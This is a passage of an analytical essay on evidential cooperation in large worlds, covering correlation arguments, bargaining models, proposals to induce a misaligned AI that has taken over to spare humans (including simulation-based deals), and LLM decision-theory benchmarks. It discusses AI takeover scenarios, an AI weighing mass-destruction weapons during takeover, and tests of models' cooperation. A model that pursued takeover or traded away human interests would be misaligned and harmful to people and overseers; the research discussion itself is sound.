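Oesterheld defends the assumption by arguing that a decision theory is about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have, so the same theory works for any goals, good or bad. He imagines a donation game among 20 pure sadists, with hours of torturing someone as the prize. If their decisions correlate strongly enough, each sadist gets more of what he wants by cooperating, just as Hofstadter's players do, even though a moral person would want them to defect.

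He also considers the possibility that all rational agents eventually discover the same moral truths, which would leave them nothing to trade. He sees no sign of this. Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, for example, agree that decision theory should account for more than causation, but their values differ considerably.

This argument shows that a decision theory *can* go with any goals, but ECL depends on the two being only loosely associated in practice. A person of any religion can speak Portuguese, yet most Portuguese speakers are Christians, because people tend to get both their language and their religion from their upbringing. Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may be somewhat associated, but he thinks it very unlikely that the association is strong enough to make ECL much less important.

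### How weak the correlation can be

Whether he is right depends on how strongly an agent's decisions correlate with those of agents who have different values, compared with those of agents who have the same values. Suppose a million civilisations value music and a million value forests. As before, each can produce 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other kind values.

Suppose one music-lover's decision to help raises the probability that each other music-lover helps by 1 percentage point, and the probability that each forest-lover helps by 0.1 points. She should expect about 1,000 more forest-lovers to help, which brings 3,000 more units of music. But she should also expect about 10,000 more music-lovers to help, each giving up a unit of music. Her decision to help is therefore bad news by her own values, because it implies a net loss of about 7,000 units of music.

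If a forest-lover could make 20 units of music instead of 3, the gain would be 20,000 units and helping would be worthwhile. In a large world, then, cooperation is worthwhile if the gain per unit given up, multiplied by the relative correlation, is more than 1. The relative correlation is how much evidence a choice gives about agents with other values, as a fraction of the evidence it gives about agents with the same values.

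| Relative correlation | Units others must gain for each unit given up |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 |
| 1/3 | more than 3 |
| 1/10 | more than 10 |
| 1/100 | more than 100 |

A bigger world does not make the test easier, because doubling the number of civilisations of each kind doubles both the gain and the loss. Adding more groups of the same size doesn't help either, since each group then divides its help among more values. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden similarly compares how much evidence a choice gives about each of two factions with different values.

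In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about suffering can give others 100 units for each unit she gives up. This trade passes the test at any relative correlation above 1/100, while a 3-to-1 trade passes only above 1/3. The table is consistent with the idea that a weak correlation with each of very many agents can add up to a lot, but it adds the requirement that the correlation also be weak with agents who share the same values.

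### The argument from shared origins

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (June 2023), Buhler argues that the correlation is lopsided in this way, though he says the post does not necessarily reflect his current views. He accepts ECL in theory, but thinks it should change what a person works on only if three conditions hold. Enough of the agents whose decisions are linked with hers must have different values. She must be able to find out what those values are and how common each one is. She must also know how to serve the resulting compromise better than she would by pursuing her own goals.

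Buhler concentrates on whether an agent can find out the relevant values. Two agents with the same decision theory may still choose differently if they have seen incompatible evidence or draw different conclusions from it. Humans are erratic in this way and may react differently to the same fact depending on their mood or who tells them. Buhler thinks a person's choice after lunch is much more likely to match the one she would have made before lunch than the choice of a stranger elsewhere in the multiverse who shares her decision theory.

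Buhler draws an analogy with biology. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, they usually have a common ancestor, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features. Likewise, if two agents' decisions are linked, the most likely explanation is that they share genes, experiences or a design, and those also shape what they value. Agents linked with Alice would therefore mostly want what she wants. The few who want something else would be unrepresentative, and she would need impossibly detailed simulations to predict their goals. He concludes that she should act as if she had never heard of ECL, because if she acts on a guess, she will probably give something up and get nothing in return.

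For simplicity, Buhler treats decisions as either linked or not. But the lunch example only shows that Alice correlates more with herself than with the stranger, and the stranger could still matter if the gains from trade were large enough. If the gains were 100 to 1, a relative correlation of 2% would be enough. Buhler gives no figure, so we can't tell from his argument whether the correlation is high enough. In a footnote, he allows that the gains might be large even if very few linked agents have different values, provided there are enormously or infinitely many linked agents. The music-lovers' arithmetic counts against this, since there would also be more linked agents who share Alice's values.

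Some interventions depend less than others on knowing what distant civilisations value. Oesterheld recommended promoting things that many value systems should welcome, such as moral reflection and ordinary cooperation. Developers who remove spite from an AI need to know only that distant civilisations would rather not have an AI working against them. Developers who give an AI a sound decision theory can leave the research on those civilisations' values to the AI, which may be much better at it. Buhler's worry is a bigger problem for someone who wants to choose a career by guessing what aliens care about. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who strongly suspects that any such efforts made with our present understanding will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them turns out to be right.

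### Whether the argument extends to AIs

Buhler thought Anthony DiGiovanni had made the same case better, and considered his own post superseded. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (December 2025), DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He applies his scepticism to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

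If he is right about AIs, both correlations are doubtful. Even a misaligned AI that followed evidential decision theory perfectly would decline most trades, because it would see its own generosity mainly as evidence that AIs with the same goals were giving their resources away.

Early AIs seem to fit the argument from shared origins. An AI's goals and habits of reasoning both come from its training, much as Alice's both come from her genes and upbringing. Distant AIs that reason just as it does would probably have had very similar training, so they would tend to have similar goals.

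It is less clear whether this carries over to superintelligences. If there is one best way to reason about such decisions, very capable AIs with different goals might all arrive at it, and differences in their training would matter less. Oesterheld suggests that two AIs that use the same explicit decision theory may correlate more than two humans do. But a superintelligence could also have near-copies elsewhere that share its goals, and its decisions would correlate almost perfectly with theirs. Modest trades with agents that have other goals would be worthwhile only if convergence brought its correlation with them fairly close to that level.

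Defenders of ECL can try to describe the decision more abstractly. One commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a list of common objections with replies, suggests that very different agents all face a similar choice about whether to make a single commitment to help each other's values. Even if music-lovers' and forest-lovers' decisions about what to produce have nothing in common, their decisions about whether to make that commitment may have a lot in common. Another commenter calls this a huge crux.

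The suggestion works only if agents make the abstract choice first and then stick to it. An agent's values can influence even that choice. A civilisation with unusual goals that are hard for others to serve has less to gain from joining than one with common goals, so it might stay out. An agent that reconsiders whenever helping requires a large sacrifice is also making a choice that depends on its values.

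### Evolved aliens and misaligned AIs

The relative correlation may also differ between kinds of distant agents. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden examines what counts as an analogous action when agents are in very different situations, and derives a formula for when two groups can make a mutually beneficial deal. Which deals are possible depends partly on how much influence each group thinks it has over the other.

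An alien species about to build powerful AI faces almost the same decision as we do. Like us, it presumably evolved by natural selection, and it has to decide how much effort to put into making its AI a good partner in case alignment fails. A misaligned AI that has already taken over faces no such decision. Its closest equivalent is deciding how much to devote to other agents' values, so our decision correlates with its decision only if both are instances of a more general one. Our decisions are therefore plausibly weaker evidence about what misaligned AIs do than about what evolved aliens do.

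However, an AI that learns from vast amounts of human writing may reason more like a human than any alien does. This would apply only to our own AI, because AIs elsewhere would have learned from their own makers.

If our decisions correlate mainly with those of evolved species, and our AI's decisions correlate mainly with those of other misaligned AIs, then we have reason to cooperate by helping species like ours, but our AI's trades might go mostly towards filling distant galaxies with things that only other misaligned AIs want. For evolved species to gain much, a good share of the AI's trading partners would have to hold the values of such a species, for instance because their makers succeeded in aligning them.

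### Choosing a compromise without talking

Agents whose decisions correlate still have to work out, without communicating, what to do for each other. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. He shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which no party could do better without another doing worse.

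Agents who try to help each other can still both lose out if they don't weigh their goals the same way. Suppose A, who values music, can make either 3 units of music or 2 of forest, and B, who values forests, can make either 2 units of music or 3 of forest. If both give music and forests equal weight, A makes music, B makes forests, and there are 3 units of each. Now suppose each counts the other's goal double. A scores forests at 4 and music at 3, so it makes forests. B scores music at 4 and forests at 3, so it makes music. They end up with 2 units of each, which is worse for both than the result with equal weights.

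One way to choose the weights is to put everyone's values on a common scale, for example by scoring each party's best possible outcome as 1 and its worst as 0, and then add up the scores. Treutlein argues against choosing the compromise this way. It can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal, and so with no reason to take part.

Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a better choice. It selects the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If one deal gives two parties gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 1, it selects the first because the product is 16 rather than 9, even though the second has the larger total. He thinks the Nash solution might serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out.

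He also shows that this kind of cooperation can be stable. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each party expects to do best by its own choice, given what it can infer from that choice about the others' choices. The Nash solution can be such an equilibrium. This removes the possible objection that ECL is incoherent as game theory, but leaves open whether distant agents' choices depend on each other in the way the equilibrium requires.

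Treutlein works through several simple cases in which the gains from cooperation shrink as the parties become less confident that the other exists. In the original two-civilisation example, r had to be above 1/3 if A was certain that B existed. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B exists, the 3 units it hopes for count as 1.5, and r must be above 2/3. If A thinks the chance is one in three or lower, no correlation is high enough. In a very large world, almost every kind of civilisation may exist somewhere, so the more relevant uncertainty is how common each kind is, and therefore how much weight its values should get.

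Treutlein did most of the work for *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* in 2018, and he notes that it does not cover more recent ideas. There are several possible bargaining rules, so even agents willing to cooperate could pick different ones and lose some of the gains.

### Correlations that nobody can check

Soto points out a difficulty that affects both humans and AIs. Suppose Alice and Bob are two computer programs that can read each other's code, but neither can predict exactly what the other will do. Bob's action is a fixed mathematical fact. When Alice estimates that Bob is more likely to cooperate if she does, she is describing her own uncertainty about that fact.

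Beliefs about what would follow from each possible action are harder to correct than ordinary mathematical beliefs, because a person takes only one of the actions and can't check what the others would have led to. For example, Alice might consider a commitment that she hopes will encourage cooperation, but decide against it because her methods of prediction suggest that Bob would react badly. Bob's methods suggest that he would have responded in kind, and he is surprised when she does nothing. They miss out on a deal that both wanted, and neither learns that anything was wrong with their methods, because Alice never made the commitment.

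Discussion may not help, because Bob has to interpret whatever Alice tells him with the same methods that led to the disagreement. The two could occasionally try actions at random, but they would lose value by doing so and might disrupt cooperation that was already working. Soto is still mildly optimistic. He expects powerful minds to converge on similar enough methods, and puts the chance that superintelligences fail to coordinate because their methods differ at 20%, assuming coordination is their only goal.

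Distant cooperation is a harder case than Alice and Bob's, because civilisations that can never observe each other can't check even the prediction whose condition came true. So two researchers who disagree about whether our relative correlation with aliens is a tenth or a hundredth can't settle it by observing the aliens.

### What each side would have to show

To defend ECL as a practical guide, its supporters need to find trades in which the gain for others, multiplied by the relative correlation, exceeds 1. Showing that agents with different values sometimes reason alike isn't enough. Supporters could look for trades with very large gains, or show that agents decide about cooperation at an abstract level, where their values make less difference. Sceptics need to show that the correlation falls too quickly as values diverge for the gains from trade to compensate. Almost everyone would grant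 their weaker claim that we correlate best with those who share our values.

Researchers could test part of this by training copies of one model to pursue different goals, putting them in one-shot dilemmas, and measuring how closely their choices still match when something other than the goals changes, such as the wording of the problem or the arguments the models have read. Copies of the same model have a shared origin, so this is an easy case for correlation across values. If different goals broke the correlation even here, DiGiovanni's position would look much stronger. If the correlation survived, that would be some evidence about AIs built in similar ways, but very little about minds that evolved or learned elsewhere.

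## What a cooperative misaligned AI would be worth

A misaligned AI that wants only to compute digits of pi will turn most of what it can reach into computers, whether it trades with distant civilisations or ignores them. Acausal-cooperation work makes sense as a fallback only if the AI that trades is much better by human values than the one that doesn't. Four groups might gain from its cooperation, and each group's gains matter to us under different assumptions.

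| Who gains | Why we would care | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Distant civilisations that share some of our values | We already want some of what they want | The AI trades with civilisations like these |
| Distant civilisations with other values | ECL gives us a reason to help them | Our decisions correlate with theirs |
| Humans on Earth | The AI spares us or leaves us a small share | Some distant agents want this and can pay for it |
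| The AI itself and distant AIs like it | ECL gives us a reason to help misaligned AIs | Our decisions correlate with those of misaligned AIs |

### Civilisations that share some of our values

If the AI grows forests for a distant civilisation, we gain to the extent that we value forests too. Finnveden guesses that the average value overlap between us and a random evolved civilisation with universe-wide values is about 18%. He gives himself a one-in-three chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as wanting as much pleasure as possible, and thinks a third of these civilisations might want the same thing. Otherwise he expects to have complicated values that depend on accidents of human evolution, and to care a tenth as much about benefits to other civilisations as about benefits to his own values. This gives 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or about 18%.

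This figure leaves out civilisations that misaligned AIs control. If half of our AI's trading partners were AIs whose goals are worthless to us, the average overlap would fall to 9%.

We also have to subtract what the partners give up. In the 3-to-1 trades from the earlier examples, a forest-loving civilisation gets 3 units of forest from our AI but gives up 1 unit at home to compute digits in return. Its net gain of 2 units is worth 0.36 to us at an overlap of 18%. The AI also gains 2 units of digits, which are worth nothing to us. An AI that looks for deals may also be less inclined to fight or threaten its neighbours, which can help distant civilisations.

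### How much ECL adds

ECL may give us a reason to care about distant civilisations beyond this overlap. To estimate how much, Finnveden compares benefiting our own values by x units with benefiting the values of a random distant civilisation by 1 unit. Making a misaligned AI more cooperative is like helping a random civilisation, because we don't know who its partners will be.

Let f be the average value overlap. Without ECL, a benefit of 1 unit to a random civilisation is worth f to us, so we should help ourselves whenever the benefit to us, x, is greater than f.

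With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what other civilisations choose. Finnveden assumes that they face the same two options, with a similar x. Let c be our correlation with a particular civilisation and v our value overlap with it. If we help ourselves, the probability that this civilisation helps itself rises by c, and its doing so is worth x × v to us. If we help a random civilisation, the probability that this one does likewise rises by c, and its doing so is worth f to us. In a very large world these effects swamp the direct effect of our own action. Writing Σ for a sum over all civilisations, helping ourselves is worth x × Σcv and helping a random civilisation is worth f × Σc. The two are equal when

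x = f × Σc / Σcv

Without ECL they were equal at x = f. ECL therefore multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by Σc / Σcv.

Finnveden rewrites this in terms of two averages. He calls our average correlation with other civilisations a when he weights it by how much their values overlap with ours, and b when he weights it by how much they don't. Among N civilisations, the overlaps add up to Nf and the lacks of overlap to N(1 − f). So Σcv is aNf, and Σc is aNf + bN(1 − f). Dividing one by the other gives

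multiplier = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

For example, suppose there are 100 million civilisations, of which 18 million share our values completely and 82 million don't share them at all. Our choice raises the probability of a matching choice by 3 percentage points for those that share our values and by 1 point for the rest. If we help a random civilisation, we should expect 540,000 civilisations with our values and 820,000 others to do the same. Each of these 1.36 million acts is worth 0.18 to us, for a total of about 245,000. If we help ourselves instead, we care only about the matching choices of the 540,000 civilisations with our values, which are worth 540,000x. Helping ourselves is better only if x is above 0.45. Without ECL the threshold was 0.18, so ECL makes helping others about 2.5 times as valuable relative to helping ourselves.

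The ratio b/a is the relative correlation, about which Buhler and DiGiovanni are very sceptical. Finnveden says he feels "pretty clueless" about it and uses 1/3.

| Average overlap (f) | Relative correlation (b/a) | Multiplier | Value to us of 1 unit for a random civilisation, with ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 1/3 | about 17 | 0.35 |
| 18% | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

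ECL can multiply our concern for a random civilisation many times over without making it large. With an overlap of only 2%, ECL multiplies that concern by 17, but we still care less than someone who started with an overlap of 50%. Finnveden explains that the concern from overlap and the concern from ECL roughly add up, so ECL changes little for people who already care a lot about aliens. If the relative correlation is zero, ECL adds nothing.

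Finnveden calls his numbers "terrible" and expects that with more thought he would put the multiplier somewhere between 1.5 and 10. At an overlap of 18%, a multiplier of 1.5 requires a relative correlation of only about 0.11. A multiplier of 10 requires an overlap of 10% or less, unless we correlate better with civilisations that don't share our values than with those that do.

He is also unsure about averaging over the two kinds of values he might end up with. If he kept them apart, the multiplier would be about 1.7 for the simple values and 4 for the complicated ones. He also assumes that other civilisations' opportunities to help others are about as good as ours, which he calls "a bit shaky". If making an AI cooperative is unusually easy for us, their matching efforts will benefit us less than ours benefit them.

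Finnveden's biggest omission is how valuable such work would be without ECL. If making misaligned AI more cooperative were worth a millionth as much as aligning it, a multiplier of 2.5 would raise this to 2.5 millionths. Anyone comparing the fallback with alignment, as Soto does, therefore has to estimate the value without ECL separately.

### Goods that many agents value slightly

Finnveden's model treats each act as helping a single civilisation, but some goods serve many value systems at once, like the common good in the example of the million galaxy owners. Forethought argues that ECL is very well suited to funding such goods. Whether ECL favours an agent funding the common good depends on how many correlated agents also value it, compared with how many share her private goal.

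The same comparison applies to a misaligned AI. Suppose our AI mainly wants digits but also values happiness a millionth as much. Ten billion distant agents who value happiness will make the same choice it does, and 1,000 of them also want digits. If it switches one unit of resources from digits to happiness, it should expect 10 billion more units of happiness, worth 10,000 units of digits to it, and 1,000 fewer units of digits, so it should switch. If 100,000 of those agents wanted digits, it would expect to lose 100,000 units and should keep computing digits. Forethought's writers disagree about how closely agents' private goals correlate with their ways of deciding, and so about how large the gains are.

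Ordinary cooperation to fund common goods works best when many parties share the cost, but a single AI that held all the power on Earth would have nobody to share it with. ECL would give even that AI enormous numbers of partners. ECL also removes the temptation to free-ride, because an agent that keeps its resources for itself should expect correlated agents to do the same.

If this is right, a misaligned AI's faint concern for something humans value could matter a great deal. But an AI that cares only about digits would have no common good to fund. The argument also fails for an AI that devotes a fixed fraction of its resources to each of its goals, whatever the returns. Forethought notes that people often behave this way, since they rarely give much more after learning that a charity is extremely effective.

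The common goods might not be valuable, either. Agents could agree on excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or on leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves. Civilisations capable of ECL might mostly share a preference for survival and growth, because these are useful for almost any goal. Forethought also worries about threats, since a group whose members care about the same thing is easier to threaten.

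Preventing suffering may be one of the safer candidates for a goal that other agents share. Finnveden suggests that many more aliens may share our concern about suffering than our picture of a good future, which might depend on details of human psychology. If ten times as many agents shared the concern but correlated with us half as strongly on average, ECL would multiply the value of work on reducing suffering by five, relative to work on that future.

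### Whether anyone would pay an AI to spare us

A misaligned AI could leave humans alive while giving up very little. Forethought points out that our solar system contains a negligible fraction of the accessible universe's resources, and that the AI could probably prevent us from competing with it without interfering much with our happiness. Forethought considers it "reasonably likely" that trade with distant civilisations would lead an AI to spare us. That trade requires a civilisation that wants us alive and can offer the AI something in return.

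The buyers might be humans, or beings much like them, in worlds where alignment succeeded. The forum post *Even if we lose, we win* presents this as a form of insurance. Alice and Bob each have $10, and a coin toss decides which of them gets another $10. Their utility is the logarithm of their own money, so an extra dollar matters less the more they have. If the winner keeps the whole prize, each has an expected utility of about 2.65. If they agree to split it, each has $15 for certain and a utility of about 2.71, so both should agree.

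Suppose there is a 10% chance that we align the first powerful AI and a 90% chance that its only goal is to make paperclips. The aligned AI and the paperclip AI exist in different worlds, but if they could predict each other well enough, they could make a deal in which each uses 10% of its universe for a human utopia and 90% for paperclips. We would then get a tenth of a universe for certain instead of a 10% chance of a whole one.

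One commenter objects that the total amount of utopia stays the same, because humans in the successful worlds lose whatever humans in the failed worlds gain. The post's author accepts this and compares the deal to insurance, which can be worth buying even though it doesn't increase expected wealth. The deal is worthwhile for someone who would much rather have a small utopia everywhere than a large one in a few worlds, but not for someone who only wants to maximise the total. The author's confidence in the post has since fallen to about 50%.

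David Matolcsi makes a more concrete proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humans succeed in aligning AI, he wants them to run many simulations of civilisations about to build it. They would give ten real planets to any misaligned AI that took over in a simulation but let the simulated people live, provided that, before it was clever enough to test whether its world was real, it had bound itself never to harm them. Any other misaligned AI that took over would get at most a server to run on.

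An AI that takes over in our world would have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. By sparing us, it would give up one planet if its world is real and gain ten if it isn't. For an AI that values each planet equally, sparing us is worthwhile if the probability of being in a simulation is more than 1 in 11. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory could have reason to spare us, because inside a simulation its good behaviour would cause the reward. If so, developers might not need to give an AI an evidential decision theory to protect humans this way.

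Matolcsi was responding to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who denies that decision theory secures good treatment for us. Soares argues that a paperclip AI, however sophisticated its decision theory, cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. It would not feel goodwill towards us merely because we built it or reason as it does. Matolcsi agrees that someone has to offer the AI something in return for treating us well. They mostly disagree about whether enough parties would be willing to do so.

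Soares doubts that enough human civilisations succeed. Even if he thought we had a 20% chance of aligning AI, he wouldn't conclude that a fifth of the worlds that started out like ours will succeed, because the outcome may already be close to certain for reasons we don't yet understand. If success required 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, only one world would succeed for about every 38 sextillion that failed. Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they would struggle to secure one star for the rest of us.

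Matolcsi replies that a human civilisation whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago might be just as good a buyer as one that split off recently. He also asks why Soares works on AI safety instead of buying malaria nets if our fate is so nearly settled. Soares answers that he doesn't know which way it is settled, so his work may still matter. Soares agrees that different events 50 years ago could very likely have led to success, but points out that buyers from worlds that split off so early would have many more failed civilisations to rescue.

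Soares also worried that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to compensate. One failed world might produce an AI whose goal is paperclips, and another an AI whose goal is giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks the survivors could simulate how such AIs arise and compensate each kind in proportion to how often it appears. Soares at first argued that most of the compensation would go to AIs that never existed anywhere. He withdrew this objection after discussing it privately with Matolcsi while they worked out the terms of a bet.

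Survivors might also lose interest in keeping their side of the deal. Matolcsi wants to commit himself now, because he expects that after a million safe years he may no longer feel like giving up ten planets to save one. A commenter compares this to a child vowing to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would probably keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures, and he is asking for about the same fraction. The AI doesn't need to be sure that the survivors will keep the deal, because ten planets for one is still a good offer if it thinks the chance is one half.

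Soares still expects other buyers to matter more. Aliens near enough to meet the AI could buy stored copies of human minds from it for their own reasons, and they might do very strange things with us. He also discusses many species insuring each other against building a misaligned AI, but expects high premiums because the members would tend to fail together.

Matolcsi therefore has a reasonable case that some agents would want to save us and would have the resources to do so, but not that they would outbid everyone else. Other misaligned AIs might also make offers for Earth. He thinks they would lose, because an AI that values all planets equally would never give up several planets for one, while some humans would.

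Sparing humanity may also require the AI to give up more than one planet's worth of resources. An AI trying to expand quickly might want to turn the whole Earth into factories, and working around us could slow it down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. Allowing for rival aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million per year, and thinks the survivors could give the AI more than that in return. But his proposal does little for people who stand in the AI's way during the takeover. If the AI could gain control faster by using weapons of mass destruction, its chance at the whole universe would outweigh any planets it lost as a penalty.

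Training AIs to cooperate through trade matters only for AIs that would otherwise turn down a good deal. If almost any AI would accept distant offers to spare us, the training is unnecessary, and if nobody makes an offer, it is useless. Forethought suggests reducing the chance that an AI wants to harm us or cares especially about what happens on Earth in the next few years, since either would mean it gives up more by sparing us. Forethought adds that some concern for what humans want would help if trade failed.

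### AIs that want everything or nothing

Insurance appeals to agents who gain less from each additional unit of resources than from the one before. An AI whose utility rises faster than its resources would rather gamble. The table shows how three AIs would compare a 90% chance of controlling a whole universe with a guaranteed 90% share of it.

| The AI's utility | 90% chance of everything | Guaranteed 90% share | Does it accept the share? |
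|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of its resources | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Proportional to its resources | 0.90 | 0.90 | Indifferent |
| Square of its resources | 0.90 | 0.81 | No |

*Even if we lose, we win* concludes that an AI of the last kind would refuse to cooperate acausally at all. That is true when the buyers offer only as much as they ask for in expectation, but they could offer more. Suppose the AI is equally likely to win a universe of 1,000 planets or to get nothing, and its utility is the square of the number of planets it controls. Giving up one planet where it wins would reduce its utility by 1,000² − 999² = 1,999. Ten planets where it loses would add only 100, so it would refuse Matolcsi's terms. It would accept 45 planets, which would add 2,025. In a universe of a trillion planets, it would need about 1.4 million planets, only about a millionth of the total. An AI that cared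 only about controlling everything would refuse any offer.

There is a case for giving AIs diminishing returns to resources, even if buyers exist and are generous. But an AI with diminishing returns also has less to gain from seizing the whole universe, so the AIs most likely to attempt a takeover may be the hardest to buy off.

### Norms among distant agents

Our survival might not depend on individual deals. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks distant agents would do better to work out what nearly all of them could agree on than to bargain in pairs. They could do this by reasoning about each other's arguments, without running simulations that need a lot of computing power. He sees human moral philosophy as a rough attempt to find such common ground.

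Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries. People should ask before entering someone's home, and by the same principle aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He also expects norms that allow species to go on existing, since most existing species want to. An AI that followed these norms might leave us alone even if no distant agent cared about humans in particular. But Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them, and he doesn't regard such norms as a solution to AI safety.

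Bostrom's related idea of a "cosmic host" refers to the very powerful beings, if any exist, whose preferences and agreements set the norms at the largest scale. They might be alien superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or civilisations that cooperate without contact. He argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects the host's norms, and that insisting on our own at any cost could be arrogant.

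Both ideas would make a cooperative AI more valuable than an uncooperative one. On Critch's view, the norms would probably protect us. Bostrom's argument would give us a reason to respect the host's norms even where they conflict with what we want, so the AI's good behaviour might not benefit humans at all. Neither Critch nor Bostrom can check what distant agents have agreed on, if anything.

### The AI's own values

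So far we have given the AI's own gains no value, since we don't care about digits of pi. ECL could change this if our decisions correlate with those of distant misaligned AIs.

Finnveden considers ECL with AIs more speculative than ECL with evolved aliens. He would be surprised if ECL gave us reason to care about a random AI's values more than half as much as our own. Giving those values some weight would make an AI takeover slightly less bad, since at least the AI would get what it wanted, but he thinks preventing one would still be at least half as valuable as if we gave them no weight.

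Developers who accepted the argument could try to give an AI goals that distant AIs would approve of, in case it turned out misaligned. But this could backfire on them if the AI then spent resources on things only other AIs want and had less to offer civilisations that share our values.

Forethought describes another test, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would simulate AIs in a situation like our own, deciding whether to hand power to an alien intelligence they have designed. If the simulated AIs gave power to an intelligence that would itself be cooperative in this way, we might have a reason to give power to them. We might also be in such a simulation ourselves, in which case cooperating could lead someone to give us power. Forethought finds the idea "incredibly complicated" and says only that more analysis might show whether it has merit.

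Leaving out misaligned AIs' values probably wouldn't change the estimate much. Finnveden doesn't expect misaligned AIs to control many more civilisations than evolved species and their aligned AIs do, and he thinks we have less reason to cooperate with the misaligned ones. He estimates that including them would at most double the value of making our AI behave better towards distant civilisations.

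## Whether training could produce a lasting disposition to cooperate

A cooperative misaligned AI is only useful as a fallback if developers can produce one, and they would have to do it with methods that had failed to keep the AI under control. Five conditions have to hold:

1. Developers can measure the disposition.
2. Training can shift it.
3. The shift carries over to situations unlike those in training.
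4. It survives the AI's later reflection, and any changes the AI makes to itself.
5. The AI would not have ended up with the disposition anyway.

If each of the five conditions had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. Experiments provide evidence about the first two conditions and a little about the third, while judgments about the last two rest mostly on argument.

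### Measuring how a model decides

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the set contains 537 multiple-choice questions, and Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them. The 407 questions that test understanding have correct answers, and a model that guessed would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no correct answers.

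A model can understand evidential decision theory without following it, but models that understand it better also tend to follow it more. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts that the 2024 study found models were more likely to take one box if they understood decision theory better or did better on general tests. Every model took one box in an informal check in June 2025, and so did the major models of early 2026.

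The "smoking" in that title refers to a puzzle in which a gene causes both a craving to smoke and cancer, while smoking is harmless. On a simple reading, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. A model that takes one box and also smokes may be following functional decision theory instead, or a subtler evidential theory on which the craving already provides that evidence and smoking adds none.

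Newer models understand the subject very well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the understanding questions right. The answers about attitudes are harder to interpret. Cooper went through the questions on which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully side with evidential decision theory, and set 16 of them aside because they also test something else. One asks whether an assistant who notices that a training program will make an AI decide causally must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but someone with a different decision theory could also give it.

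*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked to name the correct decision theory. This may not help ECL, because functional decision theory may not support cooperation between agents with different goals. One commenter on the paper also suspects that models say what they expect the questioner to want to hear, since people who bring up functional decision theory usually favor it.

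*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100%, with ten trials at each setting. Without a similarity score, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by 60 to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

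The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. In their written reasoning, they often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and worked out which choice would give them a higher payoff. They seldom mentioned the players' joint welfare. This is encouraging for the fallback, because a misaligned AI could reason the same way without caring about anyone else.

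Some models also cooperated when the score was meaningless. Of the five models that Kundu and colleagues tested on this, only two identified a score based on random die rolls or coin tosses as noise. When that score was 100%, even those two sometimes cooperated, one in about a quarter of trials and the other in about two-thirds. An AI that responds merely to the word "similar" might cooperate with distant civilisations for a bad reason and stop when it noticed the mistake.

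None of these tests measures ECL itself. If DiGiovanni is right about shared values, an AI could pass all of them and still decline to trade with aliens.

### Shifting the disposition by training

The *Kimi* experiment shows that narrow training can change a model's views on decision theory, although it moved them away from ECL. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. In one prompt, two vendors at a fair each choose whether to hold their price or cut it. Each gains 1 if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, that vendor gains 2 and the other loses 1.

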